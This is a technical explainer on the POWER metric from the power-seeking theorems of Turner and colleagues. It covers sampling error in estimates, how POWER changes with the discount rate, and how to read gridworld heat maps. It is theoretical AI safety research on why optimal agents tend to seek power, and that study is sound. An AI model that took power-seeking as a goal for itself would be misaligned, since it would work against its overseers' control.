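The smaller the differences a study interprets, the more precise its POWER estimates must be. Harris and simonsdsuo compare positions in a maze that two agents share. When the agents can pass through each other, one of them has a POWER of 0.680 in one position and 0.653 in another. When they cannot, its POWER is 0.640 in the first position and 0.651 in the second, which reverses the order. Estimates accurate to within 0.01 would not be enough to establish the second ordering, because opposite errors could account for the whole gap of 0.011. Suppose the standard deviation is about 0.2 and the errors in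 the two estimates are independent. With 1,000 reward functions, the standard error of the difference is 0.009, so the gap could easily be noise. With 10,000, the standard error is 0.0028, and the gap is nearly four times as large.

### Subtracting the sampled reward

Step 3 subtracts the reward that the state received in that draw. A programmer could instead subtract the known average reward of 1/2 every time, or average the optimal values first and correct for the current state afterwards. Both alternatives give the same expected answer, but their estimates are far noisier for short-sighted agents.

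The optimal value includes R(s) in full, so subtracting 1/2 instead of R(s) leaves a remainder of R(s) − 1/2, which step 4 multiplies by (1−γ)/γ. This factor is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99, where the mistake is harmless, but it is 1 at γ = 0.5 and 99 at γ = 0.01. A uniform reward has a standard deviation of 0.289, so at γ = 0.01 the multiplied remainder has a standard deviation of about 28.6. Even with 10,000 reward functions, the standard error is 0.29, more than half the distance between the lowest possible POWER of 1/2 and the upper limit of 1. Reducing it to 0.002 would take about 200 million reward functions.

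Turner's version of the estimator avoids the problem. It averages (1−γ) · V*(s′), where s′ is the next state under the optimal policy. By the Bellman equation, this equals the result of step 4, but the formula doesn't use the current state's reward. It also doesn't divide by γ, so it works even at γ = 0.

### Reusing the same reward functions

Value iteration computes the values of all states together, so a program that follows the five steps compares every state on the same set of reward functions. Drawing a new set for each state would also be valid, but it would hide small differences between states.

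Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that if the agent can step from either of two states to the other, the states' POWER differs by at most 1−γ for rewards between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring gridworld cells can therefore differ by at most 0.01. The theorem also covers distributions that consist of a single reward function, so the same limit applies to every draw. If both cells are evaluated on the same sampled reward functions, the difference between them on each draw has a standard deviation of at most 0.01, and with 10,000 draws the standard error of the estimated difference is at most 0.0001.

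The standard error of the difference would be much larger with separate draws. In a 3×3 gridworld with a far-sighted agent, each reward function contributes a value close to the highest of nine uniform draws, which has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Two separate sets of 10,000 reward functions then give a standard error of about 0.0013 for the difference. Matching the precision of the shared set would take more than 160 times as many draws.

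Sharing reward functions helps for the same reason when one plots POWER against the discount rate. In the waiting game, raising γ from 0.90 to 0.91 raises POWER at start by 0.0015. If the program draws 10,000 new reward functions for each value of γ, the standard error of the change is 0.0026, so the plotted curve will zigzag and often fall where the true curve rises. If it uses the same reward functions for every γ, no reward function's contribution changes by more than 0.01, and the standard error of the change is at most 0.0001.

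However, the levels are no more accurate than before. If the shared set contains unusually high rewards, the whole curve or map will be too high, perhaps by 0.002 or 0.003, and readers can't detect this from its smooth appearance. Repeating the run with a different set of reward functions shows how large the shift is.

### Solving for many reward functions at once

Value iteration starts again for every reward function, even though the environment stays the same. Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to avoid this repetition by first training a system without any particular reward function, so that it can then produce a good policy for whichever reward function it is given. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), one prominent family of methods can obtain a near-optimal policy for a new task without further training or planning, often by solving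 a simple regression problem.

These methods build on successor features. Features are numbers that describe a state, and a policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of those numbers when following the policy. If a reward function is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of its successor features. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the policy can then be evaluated on a new task just by changing the weights. In a small MDP, the features can indicate which state the agent is in. Every reward function is then a weighted sum of features, and a policy's successor features are its visit distribution.

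POWER requires the best policy for each reward function, so evaluating a fixed policy is not enough. Given a new reward function, generalized policy improvement chooses the action in each state that has the highest value under any policy in a stored collection. The resulting policy is generally only approximately optimal for that reward function.

In very small MDPs, the collection can include every visit distribution that can be best from a given state. There are three from start in the waiting game and 25 from a corner of the 3×3 gridworld. For each new reward function, the program can compute the 3 or 25 weighted sums and take the largest, which gives the exact optimal value without value iteration. This combines the list from the exact method with random sampling and avoids the difficult integrals. It fails in larger grids because the list becomes too long, and leaving out any useful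 distribution makes the estimate of POWER too low.

Newer methods replace the list with a continuous family of policies. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes universal successor features, where each policy is labelled by a vector z and trained to be optimal for the reward function whose feature weights are z. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, also learn the features. Given a new reward function, the system fits it as closely as possible with the learnt features and uses the fitted weights to select a policy.

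IID rewards are a poor match for this approach. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) explains that the forward-backward method approximates the agent's possible futures with a limited number of learnt features, and that its formula for values applies if a weighted sum of those features can represent the reward function. A few features may be enough when neighbouring states have similar rewards, but IID rewards have no such pattern. On average, d features can reproduce only a fraction d/n of the variance of IID rewards over n states, which is 23 per cent for 50 features in a gridworld of 220 cells. The selected policy would then optimise a rough approximation of the reward function and often miss the cell with the highest reward, which matters most to a far-sighted agent. Using 220 features would avoid this loss, but it would also remove the compression that makes the method attractive.

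*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the policies are only approximately optimal, even when the features fit the reward function. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* proposes an adaptation step to find better policies within the learnt family. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) goes beyond rewards that are linear in the features. In theory, its method can retrieve every policy, including those that choose actions at random, but only with infinitely long task descriptions. In practice, it retrieves a narrower set.

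Errors of this kind do not shrink as more reward functions are sampled, and they can differ from state to state. A cell could appear to have low POWER only because the system learnt poor policies for starting there. Such methods can't safely replace value iteration when the differences of interest are around 0.01.

Value iteration is fast enough for small gridworlds. For a 31-cell maze with up to five actions per cell, solving 10,000 reward functions with 689 rounds each takes about a billion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The program can also store all 10,000 sets of values in one array and update them together without any approximation. Zero-shot methods would be more useful in environments with too many states to list, such as a simulated robot's, where ordinary value iteration cannot run. There, the average over goals would measure what a particular trained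 system can achieve, which may be well below what an optimal agent could.

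## How does a state's POWER change with the discount rate?

Computing a state's POWER at many discount rates gives a curve, with γ on the horizontal axis and POWER on the vertical axis. With IID uniform rewards, the vertical axis needs to run only from 1/2, the score of an agent with no choices, to 1. The MDP and the possible goals stay the same along the curve, and only the weight the agent gives to near and distant steps changes.

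The table shows points on five such curves. The columns for γ = 0 and γ = 1 give the limits as γ approaches those values. "Home" belongs to a two-state MDP described below.

| State | Formula | γ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Free choice between two states where the agent can stay | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
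| Start of the waiting game | 2/3 + γ²/12 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 0.714 | 0.734 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
| Home | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ) | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.611 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.584 | 0.583 |
| One forced step, then three terminal states | 1/2 + γ/4 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.750 |

### Flat, rising and falling curves

As in the four-state example, a curve is flat when every future step has the same expected reward. That reward is 1/2 in a terminal state and 2/3 when the agent can go straight to the better of two states and stay there.

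The waiting game's curve rises from 2/3 to 3/4, but it is nearly level at first, and half of the rise comes after γ = 0.71. A very short-sighted agent waits only if wait has a higher reward than candy. In those cases the reward at wait averages 2/3, and so does the higher of the chocolate and hug rewards, which the agent receives from then on. Giving slightly more weight to the later steps therefore makes no difference on average. A more far-sighted agent often accepts a low reward at wait because the reward at chocolate or hug is high. Its later rewards then tend to be higher than its first one, so giving them more weight raises POWER.

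A curve can also fall, as an MDP with only two states shows. We can call the states home and lookout. At home, the agent can stay or go to the lookout. From the lookout, it has to return home on the next step. Let H and L be the two rewards. If H is higher, the agent stays at home and receives H every time. If L is higher, it goes back and forth and receives L, H, L, H and so on. In both cases it gets the larger of H and L on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, which averages 2/3, and it gets H on steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, which averages 1/2. The odd steps have a total weight of 1/(1+γ) and the even steps have γ/(1+γ), so

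POWER(home, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ).

When γ is near 0, almost all the weight is on the next step, and POWER is close to 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the weights on odd and even steps become equal, and POWER falls toward 7/12.

At the lookout the pattern reverses, because the agent must spend its next step at home. The odd steps average 1/2 and the even steps average 2/3, so POWER rises from 1/2 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1. The two curves are mirror images that meet at γ = 1, so the same change in γ can raise one state's POWER and lower its neighbour's.

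POWER can also rise and then fall as γ increases. In one of the earlier examples, the agent can reach two states on the first step, three on the second, and only one on each later step. Its POWER is 2/3 + γ/12 − γ²/4. This rises slightly, to 0.674 at γ = 1/6, as the three-way choice starts to count. It then falls to 1/2 as γ approaches 1, because more weight goes to the steps where no choice remains.

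### When two curves cross

The curve for the last row of the table rises in a straight line from 1/2 to 3/4. At γ = 2/3, the threshold found earlier, it crosses the horizontal line for an immediate choice between two terminal states.

The forced step lowers the delayed agent's expected reward once, while the wider choice raises it on every later step. On the next step, the agent expects 1/2 instead of 2/3, a loss of 1/6. On each later step, it expects 3/4 instead of 2/3, a gain of 1/12. The next step has weight 1−γ, and all the later steps together have weight γ. At γ = 2/3, the gain exactly offsets the loss because it is half as large but has twice the weight.

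Turner and colleagues find the crossing at the same discount rate when they compare average optimal values instead of POWER. The two corrections in the definition of POWER don't cause the crossing, because they can't change the order of two states under IID rewards.

A longer delay moves the crossing to the right. With two forced steps before the three-way choice, γ must be above 0.816 for the delayed state to have more POWER, and with ten forced steps it must be above 0.960. More options move the crossing to the left. With one forced step, a delayed choice among four terminal states overtakes the immediate choice between two at γ = 0.556, and a choice among ten does so at 0.407. Below γ = 1/3, no number of terminal states is enough. The agent can't expect more than 1 per step, so it gains less than 1/3 on each later step, and those steps have too little weight to offset the loss of 1/6 on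 the forced step.

Turner illustrates the same trade-off with two roommates who can't agree on where to get ice cream today or where to live next year. They agree that one will pick the ice cream shop and the other will pick the home. The one who picks the shop has more power in the short term, and the one who picks the home has more in the long term. Which of them is more powerful depends on how much the future counts. Likewise, which of two states has more POWER depends on the discount rate, unless their POWER curves never cross.

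### Does POWER always rise with the planning horizon?

Harris states that a state's POWER always increases as γ rises and the agent's planning horizon gets longer. Harris's reason is that the state's optimal value increases with γ, since a far-sighted agent can consider strictly more options and so never does worse than a short-sighted one.

The home state is a counterexample to the idea that POWER always rises with γ. Its average optimal value grows from 1.11 at γ = 0.5 to 5.79 at 0.9 and 58.3 at 0.99. But most of that growth comes from the larger total weight of future steps, and POWER's scaling factor removes that effect. A far-sighted agent also has the same policies available as a short-sighted one, since γ only affects how the agent scores them.

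However, Harris's statement was about gridworlds, where the agent can stay in any cell. It is essentially right there, because POWER never falls as γ rises if every state has a self-loop.

To see why, take a single reward function and let W(s) = (1−γ)V*(s). This is the weighted average reward per step for an optimal agent, counting the current step. The Bellman equation becomes

W(s) = (1−γ)R(s) + γW(s′),

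where s′ is the next state under the optimal policy. Raising γ moves weight from the current reward, R(s), to the value of continuing, W(s′). An agent that can stay at s could collect R(s) on every step, so continuing optimally must be worth at least that much, and W(s′) ≥ R(s). Moving weight to W(s′) therefore can't reduce W(s). W(s′) itself depends on γ, but the same reasoning applies at s′ and at every state after it. The agent may also switch to a different policy at the higher γ, but it will do so only if that improves its score.

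POWER is the average of W(s′) over reward functions, which is the form Turner's estimator uses. W(s′) never falls for any reward function, so its average never falls either. The proof also works when actions have uncertain outcomes, as long as staying put is always possible and certain to succeed. In that case, W(s′) is replaced by its average over the possible next states.

We can also reach this result by imagining a game that ends after each step with probability 1−γ and gives only the reward of the state where it ends. The chance of ending after a given step equals that step's weight in POWER, so POWER is the expected reward of an agent that knows its goal. Suppose a shorter game has γ = 0.5 and a longer one has γ = 0.9. If the longer game continues after a step, the agent can decide at random, with probability 4/9, to stay in its current state permanently. The game ends with probability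 0.1 and the agent decides to stay with probability 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.4, which add up to the shorter game's 0.5. The agent's final state then has the same distribution as in the shorter game, so it can do at least as well in the longer one.

This imitation requires the agent to be able to stay in any state, but the lookout has no self-loop. When L is higher than H, the agent would do better to keep L but has to go home, so a longer game gives it more chances to end up with the lower reward. This one missing self-loop is enough to make POWER at home fall.

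If every state has a self-loop, a state's POWER never falls as the discount rate rises, but it can stay constant. It is constant for a terminal state and for two states that the agent can stay in or move between freely. In a 3×3 gridworld, POWER rises overall in every cell, from 3/4 to 9/10 in the corners and from 5/6 to 9/10 in the centre.

POWER can also rise with γ without self-loops, as in the waiting game, which has none at start or wait. For some reward functions, a higher γ lowers the agent's payoff in this game. If wait has a reward of 0.9, candy 0.1, chocolate 0.3 and hug 0.2, the payoff falls from about 0.9 to 0.3 as γ goes from 0 to 1, because the agent cannot remain at wait. The average still rises because the payoff increases under other reward functions more than offset such losses.

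A reader commenting on the same post asked whether a person's options can only shrink over a lifetime, which would make babies more powerful than adults. Harris agreed with the reasoning and suggested testing it with a "death" state that the agent enters after N turns and can never leave. Adding this state would make POWER fall as the discount rate rises. For example, suppose the agent chooses among three new states on each of ten turns, with no choice limiting a later one, and then dies. Its POWER at the beginning is 3/4 − γ¹⁰/4, which is almost exactly 0.75 at γ = 0.5, 0.663 at γ = 0.9 and 0.524 at γ = 0.99. POWER falls because the agent has no choice in the death state, and the weight it gives that state grows from almost none at γ = 0.5 to most of the total at γ = 0.99.

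### The limits at γ = 0 and γ = 1

As γ approaches 0, only the reward at the next step matters, so POWER approaches the expected reward of the best next state. This is k/(k+1) if the agent can choose among k next states. Three of the curves in the table begin at 2/3 because the agent has two possible next states in each case, even though its later options differ. If actions have uncertain outcomes, the agent compares the average reward of each action's possible next states.

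As γ approaches 1, the weight of any fixed number of early steps approaches zero, so only the long-run average reward matters. Turner and colleagues describe the agent's long-run behaviour with recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time a policy eventually spends in each state. A policy that ends in a terminal state spends all its time there, and one that ends in a two-state cycle spends half its time in each state. POWER at γ = 1 is the expected value of the highest average reward achievable under any of these distributions.

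At home, the agent can average H by staying or (H + L)/2 by going back and forth. The larger of these averages is (H + max(H, L))/2, so its expected value is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 7/12.

The length of the cycles matters as well as the number. Suppose the agent chooses between two separate cycles, each with two states that it must alternate between. Its POWER at γ = 1 is 37/60, or about 0.617, compared with 0.667 for a choice between two terminal states. The average of two independent rewards varies less than a single reward, so the better of two such averages tends to be lower than the better of two single rewards. At γ = 0, both choices give 2/3, because only the reward of the first state reached counts.

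In this limit, the route to the terminal states doesn't affect POWER. The start of the waiting game and the state with one forced step both approach 3/4, because each can reach three terminal states. In Turner's diagram for the roommate example, the agent begins at a fork where it can stay. One branch leads through a forced step to three terminal states, and the other leads to an immediate choice between two. Counting the fork, there are six states where the agent can stay permanently, so POWER at the fork approaches 6/7.

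Two states have the same limit if the agent can travel from either one to the other with certainty. Any long-run average reward it can get from one is then also available from the other, and the steps spent travelling don't affect the limit. This is why the curves for home and the lookout meet.

In a larger MDP, POWER at a discount rate of 0.99 can still be far from its limit as γ approaches 1. If the agent must walk through a corridor for 100 steps before choosing among three terminal states, the starting state's POWER is 0.501 at γ = 0.95, 0.592 at 0.99 and 0.726 at 0.999, with a limit of 0.75. On a linear γ axis, the curve looks flat for most of its length and then rises steeply at the right-hand edge. Plotting POWER against the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), on a logarithmic axis shows the rise much more clearly.

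### Why the curve has no jumps

Each reward function's optimal policy changes abruptly as γ varies. In the earlier waiting game, the agent takes the candy when γ is below 5/7 and waits for the chocolate when γ is above it. Turner and colleagues call such a change an optimal policy shift.

The agent's payoff is continuous at the shift from candy to chocolate. Candy yields 0.7 at every γ, and waiting for the chocolate yields 0.2 + 0.7γ, which also equals 0.7 at γ = 5/7. The plot of payoff against γ is flat up to that point and then rises to 0.9 as γ approaches 1. The payoff is continuous in general because an optimal agent changes policy only where the old and new policies are equally good.

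Averaging over reward functions removes the bends too, since the optimal policy switches at different discount rates for different reward functions. In the waiting game, as γ goes from 0 to 1, the optimal policy switches from candy to waiting for a quarter of reward functions and from waiting to candy for one in twelve. It never switches for the other two thirds. The switches are evenly spread over this range, so only one reward function in 300 has a switch between γ = 0.90 and γ = 0.91. Switching improves that reward function's payoff by at most 0.01, because the two policies are almost tied. POWER rises by 0.0015 over this interval. Less than 0.00004 of that comes from the switches, and the rest comes from the change in weights.

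The home state has no shifts because, whatever the value of γ, the agent stays if H is higher and goes back and forth if L is higher. Its POWER falls only because the weights change. Turner and colleagues show that shifts can occur in deterministic MDPs only if some reward function makes the agent choose between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one. An agent starting at home never faces this choice, because it is always either in the state with the higher reward or one step away from it.

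The general proof of continuity has four steps:

1. For any fixed policy and reward function, the value multiplied by 1−γ is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and its slope is bounded all the way from γ = 0 to γ = 1.
2. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so with bounded rewards one bound on the slope covers all of them.
3. The maximum of several functions can't change faster than the fastest of them, so the same bound applies to the optimal payoff.
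4. Averaging over reward functions preserves the bound.

POWER therefore changes by at most a constant times the change in γ. This property, called Lipschitz continuity, is stronger than having no jumps. It holds for any bounded distribution of rewards, including one with a single reward function, where the curve can have bends. The constant depends on the MDP. For the 100-step corridor, it must be at least 25, the slope of the curve at γ = 1.

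The limit at γ = 1 also exists because each reward function's set of optimal policies shifts only a finite number of times as γ varies. Turner and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of different sets one reward function can have. For the waiting game the bound is 44, although no reward function there shifts more than once. A reward function's optimal policy beyond its last shift is called Blackwell optimal. No single discount rate is high enough to be past every reward function's last shift. In the waiting game, if wait has a reward of 0, chocolate 1 and candy 0.995, the agent still takes the candy at γ = 0.99. Such cases become rare as γ approaches 1, since the share of reward functions that have yet to shift is (1−γ)/3, or one in 300 at γ = 0.99.

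Because POWER is continuous in γ, a state with strictly more POWER than another in the limit as γ approaches 1 also has more at every γ close enough to 1. How close depends on the MDP. The 100-step corridor to three terminal states gives more POWER than an immediate choice between two only when γ exceeds 0.996. At γ = 0.99, the immediate choice still gives more.

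## What do heat maps show for short-sighted and far-sighted agents?

A heat map colours every state by its POWER at one discount rate, whereas a POWER curve follows a single state across every rate. The map lets a reader see where in an environment the agent is best placed. In 2022, Harris published such maps for a single agent in three gridworlds: an open 3×3 grid, a maze, and an irregular grid of 220 cells. In each, the agent can stay in its cell or move up, down, left or right unless a wall or edge blocks it. The rewards are IID uniform, and the POWER values are estimates from POWERplay, so they include sampling error.

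For a short-sighted agent, POWER is high at every junction in the grid. For a far-sighted agent, the highest values are in a few cells near the middle of the grid. Harris describes this as POWER becoming more concentrated as the planning horizon grows. The highest values do shift position, but "concentrated" could mislead, because the differences between cells shrink towards zero as γ approaches 1.

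### Short-sighted agents and local options

Harris begins by comparing two positions on the 3×3 grid. In the bottom-left corner, the agent can go up, go right or stay, and it needs four steps to reach the opposite corner. In the centre, it has five options, and no cell is more than two steps away. The heat map shows more POWER at the centre than in the corner.

The maps are easy to check by counting cells, because POWER approaches k/(k+1) as γ approaches 0 and n/(n+1) as γ approaches 1. Here k is the number of cells the agent could be in after its next step, including its current one, and n is the number of cells in the grid. The maze has 31 open cells inside a 7×7 square.

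| Cell | Possible next cells | POWER as γ approaches 0 | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 grid, corner | 3 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 9/10 = 0.900 |
| 3×3 grid, middle of a side | 4 | 4/5 = 0.800 | 9/10 = 0.900 |
| 3×3 grid, centre | 5 | 5/6 = 0.833 | 9/10 = 0.900 |
| Maze, dead end | 2 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 31/32 = 0.969 |
| Maze, corridor | 3 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 31/32 = 0.969 |
| Maze, three-way junction | 4 | 4/5 = 0.800 | 31/32 = 0.969 |

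The short-sighted map of the maze uses a discount rate γ of 0.01, which Harris and simonsdsuo confirm when they reprint it. At that rate, rewards after the next step carry only 1 per cent of the weight, and none can exceed 1. POWER can therefore exceed its γ = 0 value, k/(k+1), by at most 0.01 × (1 − k/(k+1)). It can't fall below that value, because POWER never decreases as γ rises in a gridworld where the agent can always stay put. POWER must therefore be between 0.667 and 0.670 at dead ends, between 0.750 and 0.753 in corridor cells, and between 0.800 and 0.802 at three-way junctions.

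These figures imply that POWER is highest at junctions, lowest at dead ends and intermediate in corridors, and roughly the same at all cells of each type, as Harris reports. The numbers printed in the cells may fall outside these ranges by the sampling error, but a larger discrepancy would indicate a mistake in the program. This half of the finding also needs no further experiments, because in any gridworld with these rules and IID uniform rewards, a sufficiently short-sighted agent has the most POWER where it has the most immediate moves.

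### Far-sighted agents and global position

Harris then considers two junctions in the maze. At each, the agent can move in three directions or stay, so a short-sighted agent has a POWER of about 0.80 at both. The bottom-right cell of the maze is at least ten steps from the first junction. From the second, which is closer to the middle, the agent can reach any cell in seven steps or fewer.

An agent with γ = 0.99 will usually travel to a cell with a very high reward, even on the far side of the maze. If that cell is ten steps away, the nine steps before arrival account for 8.6 per cent of the total discount weight. If it is seven steps away, the six steps before arrival account for 5.9 per cent. An agent starting at the central junction therefore spends less time on mediocre cells, and this holds for many different goals.

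The heat map for γ = 0.99 therefore has its highest values around a few central cells. The outlying junctions still offer as many immediate moves, but they no longer have the highest values. Harris also animated the heat map as the discount rate rises from 0.01 to 0.99, showing the bright areas move from the scattered junctions to the middle of the maze.

The result is similar on the 220-cell grid, which has a much less regular layout. Nearby cells determine the short-sighted map, while the map for γ = 0.99 depends on the wider shape of the grid. Harris's description gives the short-sighted discount rate as 0.1 in one sentence and 0.01 in another. At 0.1, POWER could be up to 0.033 above the value found by counting moves, ten times as much as at 0.01, so it is worth rerunning the figure with Gladstone AI's functions before comparing numbers.

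Harris says the effect is easy to reproduce and appears in every environment the team tried, but the published evidence for single agents is a handful of maps. In the last post of the series, Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. The maps give good reason to expect far-sighted agents to have more POWER in central cells of ordinary mazes, but they don't establish which kind of centrality matters or how far-sighted the agent must be before the ranking changes.

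### Does POWER concentrate?

On the 3×3 grid, POWER becomes more evenly spread as γ rises, so it does not become concentrated in the ordinary sense of a few cells having a growing share of the total. When γ is near 0, the POWER values of the nine cells add up to 7.03, and the centre has 11.8 per cent of the total. When γ is near 1, all nine cells have almost the same POWER, and the centre's share is one ninth, or 11.1 per cent. If we count only each cell's POWER above 1/2, the centre's share falls from 13.2 per cent to the same 11.1 per cent.

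POWER looks concentrated partly because of how the maps are coloured. Each map uses yellow for its highest value and dark blue for its lowest, whatever those values are. Harris notes in footnotes that the animation rescales the colours in every frame, and that the statements about concentration refer to relative POWER for an agent with a given horizon. When a cell turns from yellow to blue, its POWER has risen, but other cells now have more.

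A three-cell corridor, where the agent can stay in its cell or step to an adjacent one, shows how much the rescaling can hide. From the middle cell, the agent can reach any cell in one step and remain there, so the middle cell's POWER is 3/4 at every discount rate.

At one end, let A be the reward of the agent's own cell, B the reward of the middle cell and C the reward of the far end. The agent can stay and receive A on every step, or it can move to the middle, receive B once, and then settle for the better of B and C. Its payoff is the larger of A and

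Y = (1−γ)B + γ · max(B, C).

As in the waiting game, A is independent of Y, so POWER is (1 + E[Y²])/2. The average of B² is 1/3, the average of max(B, C)² is 1/2, and the average of B · max(B, C) is 3/8. Putting these together gives

**POWER(end, γ) = 2/3 + γ(1+γ)/24.**

| γ | POWER at either end | POWER in the middle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6671 | 0.7500 | 0.0829 |
| 0.5 | 0.6979 | 0.7500 | 0.0521 |
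| 0.9 | 0.7379 | 0.7500 | 0.0121 |
| 0.99 | 0.7488 | 0.7500 | 0.0012 |

All four heat maps look identical when their colours are rescaled, with a yellow cell between two dark blue ones. But the difference between the yellow and blue cells' values is about 67 times smaller at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.01.

### Why neighbouring cells converge

The limit on differences between neighbouring cells, used earlier to estimate sampling error, comes from Proposition 5.5 in Turner and colleagues' paper. If the agent can step with certainty from s to s′ and from s′ to s, and all rewards lie between b and c, then

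**|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c−b)(1−γ).**

This holds because an agent at s can always imitate one that starts at s′, one step late. It first moves to s′, earning R(s′) with weight 1−γ. It then does what the other agent would have done from the start, and the rewards from those steps have total weight γ. If the other agent's payoff is P, the imitator gets (1−γ)R(s′) + γP, so the shortfall is (1−γ)(P − R(s′)). Both P and R(s′) lie between b and c, so the shortfall is at most (c−b)(1−γ). The same argument works in the other direction, and since the bound holds for every reward function, it also holds for the average.

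With IID uniform rewards, R(s′) averages 1/2, so the argument gives a tighter limit. The POWER of s′ can exceed that of s by at most (1−γ) × (POWER(s′, γ) − 1/2), which is less than (1−γ)/2. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells therefore differ by less than 0.005. In the three-cell corridor, the tighter limit is 0.0025 and the true difference is half that.

If the agent needs d steps to get from one cell to another, the limit on their difference in POWER uses 1−γᵈ instead of 1−γ. The corner and the centre of the 3×3 grid are two steps apart, so they differ by at most 0.008 at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.083 for a very short-sighted agent. In the maze, one junction is within seven steps of every cell, so no two cells are more than 14 steps apart. POWER therefore varies by at most 0.062 across the maze at γ = 0.99, less than half the 0.133 difference between dead ends and three-way junctions for a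 very short-sighted agent. The actual range is narrower because the limit assumes that the agent always walks to the better cell first, even when its goal lies in the opposite direction.

In a larger grid, a discount rate of 0.99 may not be high enough to flatten the map. This bound allows two cells 20 steps apart in the 220-cell grid to differ by 0.09. The differences also don't have to shrink steadily as the discount rate rises. Harris's two junctions have equal POWER in the limit at γ = 0, because they offer the same number of moves, and again in the limit at γ = 1. The central junction has more POWER only in between, so its advantage must first grow and later shrink. A sweep over discount rates can show where the advantage is largest if the plot preserves the size of the differences.

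### A small difference per step

POWER is an average per step, so the gap in POWER between two states can shrink even as the gap in total reward grows. Multiplying POWER by γ/(1−γ) gives the total discounted future reward the agent can expect. By this measure, the advantage of starting in the middle of the three-cell corridor rises from 0.0008 at γ = 0.01 to 0.052 at γ = 0.5 and 0.123 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 1/8 as γ approaches 1.

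The far-sighted agent therefore loses more by starting at an end than the short-sighted agent does. It is delayed once, at the beginning, and loses an eighth of a unit of reward on average. After that, it is as well off as if it had started in the middle. POWER spreads this loss over the agent's entire future. At γ = 0.99, the loss is less than 0.2 per cent of the expected total reward of about 74.

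Proposition 5.5 has the same interpretation. It limits the difference in total future reward between two neighbouring states to γ(c−b), which is always less than the difference between the best and worst possible reward for one step. A longer horizon can't make a cell's position matter more than that to an agent that can walk to the next cell.

Harris takes the maps as a hint that far-sighted agents might end up competing for the same few cells, if they all have the most POWER there, though experiments with one agent can't confirm this. The ranking of the cells supports the suggestion, since the most valuable positions do become fewer as agents become more far-sighted. But the differences between cells are small. In a maze where the agent can move freely, a far-sighted agent loses almost none of its total reward by starting one cell away from the best position. Competition would be more likely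 if another agent could shut it out of part of the maze for a long time, because then it could no longer make up the loss by walking.

### What a heat map should display

A fixed colour scale from 1/2 to 1 would make the convergence visible. The maze would begin with three distinct shades, for dead ends, corridors and junctions. As γ rose, every cell would brighten, and the shades would eventually merge. Printing the highest and lowest values and their difference beside each frame would show the same convergence in numbers.

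On a fixed colour scale, the cells of a small grid would look almost the same at γ = 0.99, and nobody could tell that the central ones rank highest. The rank order should therefore have its own map, coloured from first to last. Rank order is also what matters for the definition of power-seeking in Turner and colleagues' paper, which is purely relative. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average, however small the difference.

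Ranking cells by POWER can also mislead, especially for short-sighted agents. At γ = 0.01, any two three-way junctions in the maze differ in POWER by less than 0.002. If the junctions are far apart, the rewards that matter at one are almost unrelated to those that matter at the other, so using the same reward functions for both doesn't cancel the sampling error. With 10,000 reward functions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0023, so which junction ranks higher is largely due to chance. Cells should share a rank when their estimated POWER differs by no more than sampling error can explain.

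Raising γ in equal steps distorts an animation just as a linear γ axis distorts a curve. Between 0.01 and 0.99, about nine tenths of the frames have an effective horizon of less than ten steps, so a change at longer horizons will look sudden. Using γ = 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 spreads the frames much more evenly across short and long horizons.

To compare the patterns at different horizons, one could also plot each cell's shortfall from the upper limit n/(n+1), divided by 1−γ. For the ends of the three-cell corridor, this is (2+γ)/24, which rises only from 0.083 to 0.125 as γ goes from 0 to 1. The division removes the general shrinkage of the shortfall as γ approaches 1 and leaves the differences due to position. The axis label or legend has to include this scaling, or readers will again mistake small differences for large ones.

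### Environments with no way back

The convergence depends on the agent being able to undo its moves. In the 3×3 grid and the maze, it can get from any cell to any other, so no starting position permanently rules out a goal. Proposition 5.5 doesn't apply to steps the agent can't reverse.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with three states in separate parts of an MDP that the agent cannot move between. One is a terminal state, another works like the home state described earlier, and from the third the agent can settle in either of two states. In the limit of a far-sighted agent, their POWER values are 1/2, 7/12 and 2/3, respectively. Making the agent more patient does not bring these values closer together.

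The same thing happens in a gridworld with a one-way door. Suppose a door in the maze leads to a separate three-cell corridor from which the agent can't return. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of every cell in the maze approaches 34/35, or 0.971, because the agent can still choose among all 34 cells. The POWER of every cell in the corridor approaches 3/4. The cells on either side of the door are only one step apart, but their POWER differs by about 0.22 in this limit. The difference in total future reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the loss repeats on every later step.

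Rescaling the colours would distort this map in the opposite way. The corridor would take up the blue end of the scale, and for a very far-sighted agent all 31 maze cells would appear nearly the same yellow. This would almost hide the gradient from dead ends to central junctions that is prominent in Harris's map for γ = 0.99, even though adding the door hardly changes that gradient.

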